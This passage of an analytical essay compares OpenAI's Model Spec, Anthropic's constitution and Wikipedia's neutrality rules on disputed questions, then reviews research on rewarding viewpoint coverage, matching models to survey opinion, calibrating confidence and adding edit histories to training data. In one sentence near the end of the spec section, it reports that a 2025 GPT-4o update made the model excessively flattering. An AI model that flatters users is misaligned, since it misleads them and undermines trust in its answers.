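Developers also write down how they want their models to handle disputes. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The version OpenAI (2025) published in April 2025 includes a passage very close to Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Under this passage, the model should "fairly describe significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources", and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

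People can widely accept a claim that the evidence doesn't support, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, only acceptance in reliable sources counts. The 2025 Spec doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, but it does tell the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On most moral questions, the Spec says the model should give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery.

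In one of the Spec's examples, a model breaks the rule if it is asked whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder and replies that adopting "is often considered the better choice". Wikipedia's style guidance discourages the same kind of unattributed phrase. The Spec's approved answer on raising taxes on the wealthy gives arguments for and against but leaves out how many economists or voters support each side, so it lacks the proportion that the rule calls for.

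OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the model shouldn't choose a viewpoint by guessing what the user prefers. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in the new version, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of.

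Wikipedia's editors can't waive neutrality, even by consensus, but a ChatGPT user can with one request. Allowing this makes sense for an assistant, since people have good reasons to ask for a one-sided speech. However, a Wikipedia dispute leaves a public record of who objected and why, whereas a model usually classifies a question as settled in seconds, with no one else involved.

The hard part for both is telling live disputes from settled ones, and the new Spec may not help much with it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

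Anthropic relies more on describing the character it wants its model, Claude, to have. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for balanced information on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it wants Claude to generally say so plainly, and it warns against false balance. The constitution comes closer than the 2025 Spec to separating disputes about evidence from disputes about values, but Claude still has to judge which kind of dispute it is facing.

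Anthropic also tests for even-handedness, using a method it published in November 2025. A model receives pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests to argue for and against a policy, and another model judges whether the two answers are equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 94% of the pairs, but only 28% of its answers acknowledged opposing perspectives. Two equally confident, one-sided essays can pass, so the test measures fairness between users more than how much any single user learns about a dispute. If applied to a settled scientific question, it would penalise a model for making a weaker case for the false side.

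Written rules show what developers want, but models often fall short of them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibited. According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

### Rewarding answers for the views they cover

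If rewards make a model favour whatever earns points, developers could give points for covering a range of perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a system that does this. The model lists the perspectives it has found and then summarises them for the user. A program compares the list with a reference set of perspectives, matching them one to one so that a single vague sentence can't count for several. The reward depends mainly on the share of reference perspectives covered, with smaller amounts for avoiding repetition and following the format.

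The researchers trained several small models. The first two columns of this table show how fully answers express the reference views, scored out of 100. The other columns give coverage on OvertonBench, judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of people.

| Model | Reference views: asked for several perspectives | Reference views: trained | OvertonBench: asked | OvertonBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
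| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | not trained | 0.441 | not trained |

Training helped much more on questions like those it used than on OvertonBench's political questions, where Qwen2.5's score rose only from 0.258 to 0.273. Asking a model for several perspectives takes fewer resources and did about as well, since GPT-5.4 got the highest OvertonBench score in the comparison just because the researchers had prompted it that way.

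Without the reward for avoiding repetition, the model's answers kept getting longer during training, but their coverage was no better. When the researchers gave this reward as much weight as the one for coverage, the model's coverage of the reference views fell by about ten points.

This method could easily create false balance. A language model wrote most of the reference perspectives, and people later reviewed them. Where a question had fewer than five, the researchers had another model add more. That suits moral dilemmas, but a list of five perspectives on who wrote *Hamlet* would have to include four fringe ones, and an answer that named only Shakespeare would cover a fifth of the list. The reward also doesn't account for how many people hold a view or how strong the evidence for it is, and it doesn't penalise a model for adding distinct views that nobody holds. Developers could limit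 the training to questions about values, but they would need a reliable way to recognise them.

### Matching models to surveys

For disputes about values, developers might instead want a model to estimate accurately how opinion divides. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) corrected models' estimates of survey results without retraining the models. They used 92 questions from three large surveys, covering public health, American public opinion and moral values.

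In one of their illustrations, a question about trust in doctors has four possible answers, from "a lot" to "not at all". The model's estimates of the shares giving each answer are 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while the real shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. A regression, trained on other questions where the real shares are known, adjusts each estimate, and the results are scaled to add up to 100%, giving 25%, 59%, 8% and 8%. Alignment rises from about 82% to 95% on the researchers' measure, which takes into account how far apart the answers are on the scale.

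Across 15 models, the correction raised alignment by an average of 16.3 percentage points, and one to ten examples could be enough to train it. It helped in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method, but made the results worse for some social groups. Most of the gain came when the researchers had built the model's estimate from repeated single answers. With that method, alignment for the five main models rose from 64.0% to 84.6%. Models often contain more information about how people disagree than their single answers suggest. When the researchers asked the models for percentages instead, alignment was 80.1% before the correction and 85.1% after it.

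Part of the gain may be less impressive than it looks. When the prompt named no social group, nine of the main models' 15 corrected results on the moral values survey were exactly 80.3%. Different models are unlikely to have reached the same figure through shared knowledge. The regression may instead have learned to predict equal shares for every answer, whatever the model's output.

The correction changes an estimate of public opinion but doesn't change what a chatbot tells users. A developer could have the model report the corrected percentages in its answers, which would help with questions about the Parthenon sculptures. On factual matters, though, it would be harmful to have the model give each answer in proportion to those percentages. A chatbot matched to the invented survey about knuckles would tell 45 out of 100 users that cracking them causes arthritis.

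### Training accurate hedges

Developers can reward accurate confidence directly with the Brier score, which is best on average when a model states its real chance of being right. Raters who dislike doubt may reward exaggerated confidence, but the Brier score penalizes, on average, both exaggeration and needless hedging, such as hedging about who wrote *Hamlet*.

Training a model to express the right level of confidence requires someone to know the right answers. Developers can train on trivia and hope that the calibration carries over to questions about Homer, but Liu and Cohan's results are discouraging, because GPT-5's hedges stood for quite different levels of confidence on different kinds of questions. Chhikara notes that existing calibration training reduces the error but remains sensitive to changes in the type of question. One earlier experiment improved calibration by steering a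 model's stated confidence, and another by training a model to list several diagnoses with probabilities, but neither tested scholarly disputes.

Chhikara tried a simpler method, based on research showing that overconfident people become less sure when they consider alternatives. Each model saw the right answer among three plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o's calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.450 to 0.037, mostly because the model got more answers right. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, while the figures imply that its average stated confidence fell from roughly 80% to between 70% and 77%. A list of theories about the *Iliad* wouldn't supply the right one, so there is little reason to expect the same gain.

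On the easy questions, the alternatives slightly increased GPT-4o's calibration error, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara attributes this to inflated confidence, but GPT-4o got 95.6% of those questions right when shown the alternatives, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.044 of the error, and the rest must be underconfidence. The alternatives seem to have lowered the model's confidence in some correct answers, and a list of alternative authors could do the same to its answer about *Hamlet*.

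### Putting the dispute back into the data

The remaining proposals would change the pretraining text by adding talk pages, old versions of articles, or labels showing where a text came from. This would make sense if Wikipedia's wording is a cause of the problem. Researchers have tested source labels for other purposes, such as training models with less text, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of these additions makes a model's confidence in disputed claims more accurate.

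Training on old versions would expose a model to editors' disagreements, but raw histories would be a poor guide to the evidence. If one editor changes the author of *Hamlet* to Francis Bacon 20 times in a year and others revert every change, the history contains 21 versions that name Shakespeare and 20 that name Bacon. A model that learned from these frequencies would give the two names almost equal probability. Developers could weight each version by how long it lasted. If each Bacon version lasted ten minutes, together they would receive about 0.04% of the weight for that year. But this weighting would give the most weight to text that nobody dared to change, as in the Croatian edition during the 2010s.

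Talk pages contain editors' reasons as well as reverts, so a model trained on them might learn why a claim is disputed. They also contain arguments about editors' conduct, and one persistent contributor can write more than all the specialists combined. Filters that select polished prose might remove much of this material before training, so developers would have to decide whether to exempt talk pages.

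A short label noting that editors have fought over an article would take less work, and the controversy measure M could supply it automatically. But "Global warming" was among the five most disputed articles in English by 2010, when the great majority of climate scientists already agreed that humans were causing it. A model that learned to hedge wherever it saw the label would become less accurate about the climate. The label would need to distinguish disputes among editors from disputes among experts, and somebody would have to check the literature to tell which was which.

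Source labels avoid this problem because they only record who published a claim. But they might lead the model to attribute every claim, presenting even the shape of the Earth as one source's opinion.
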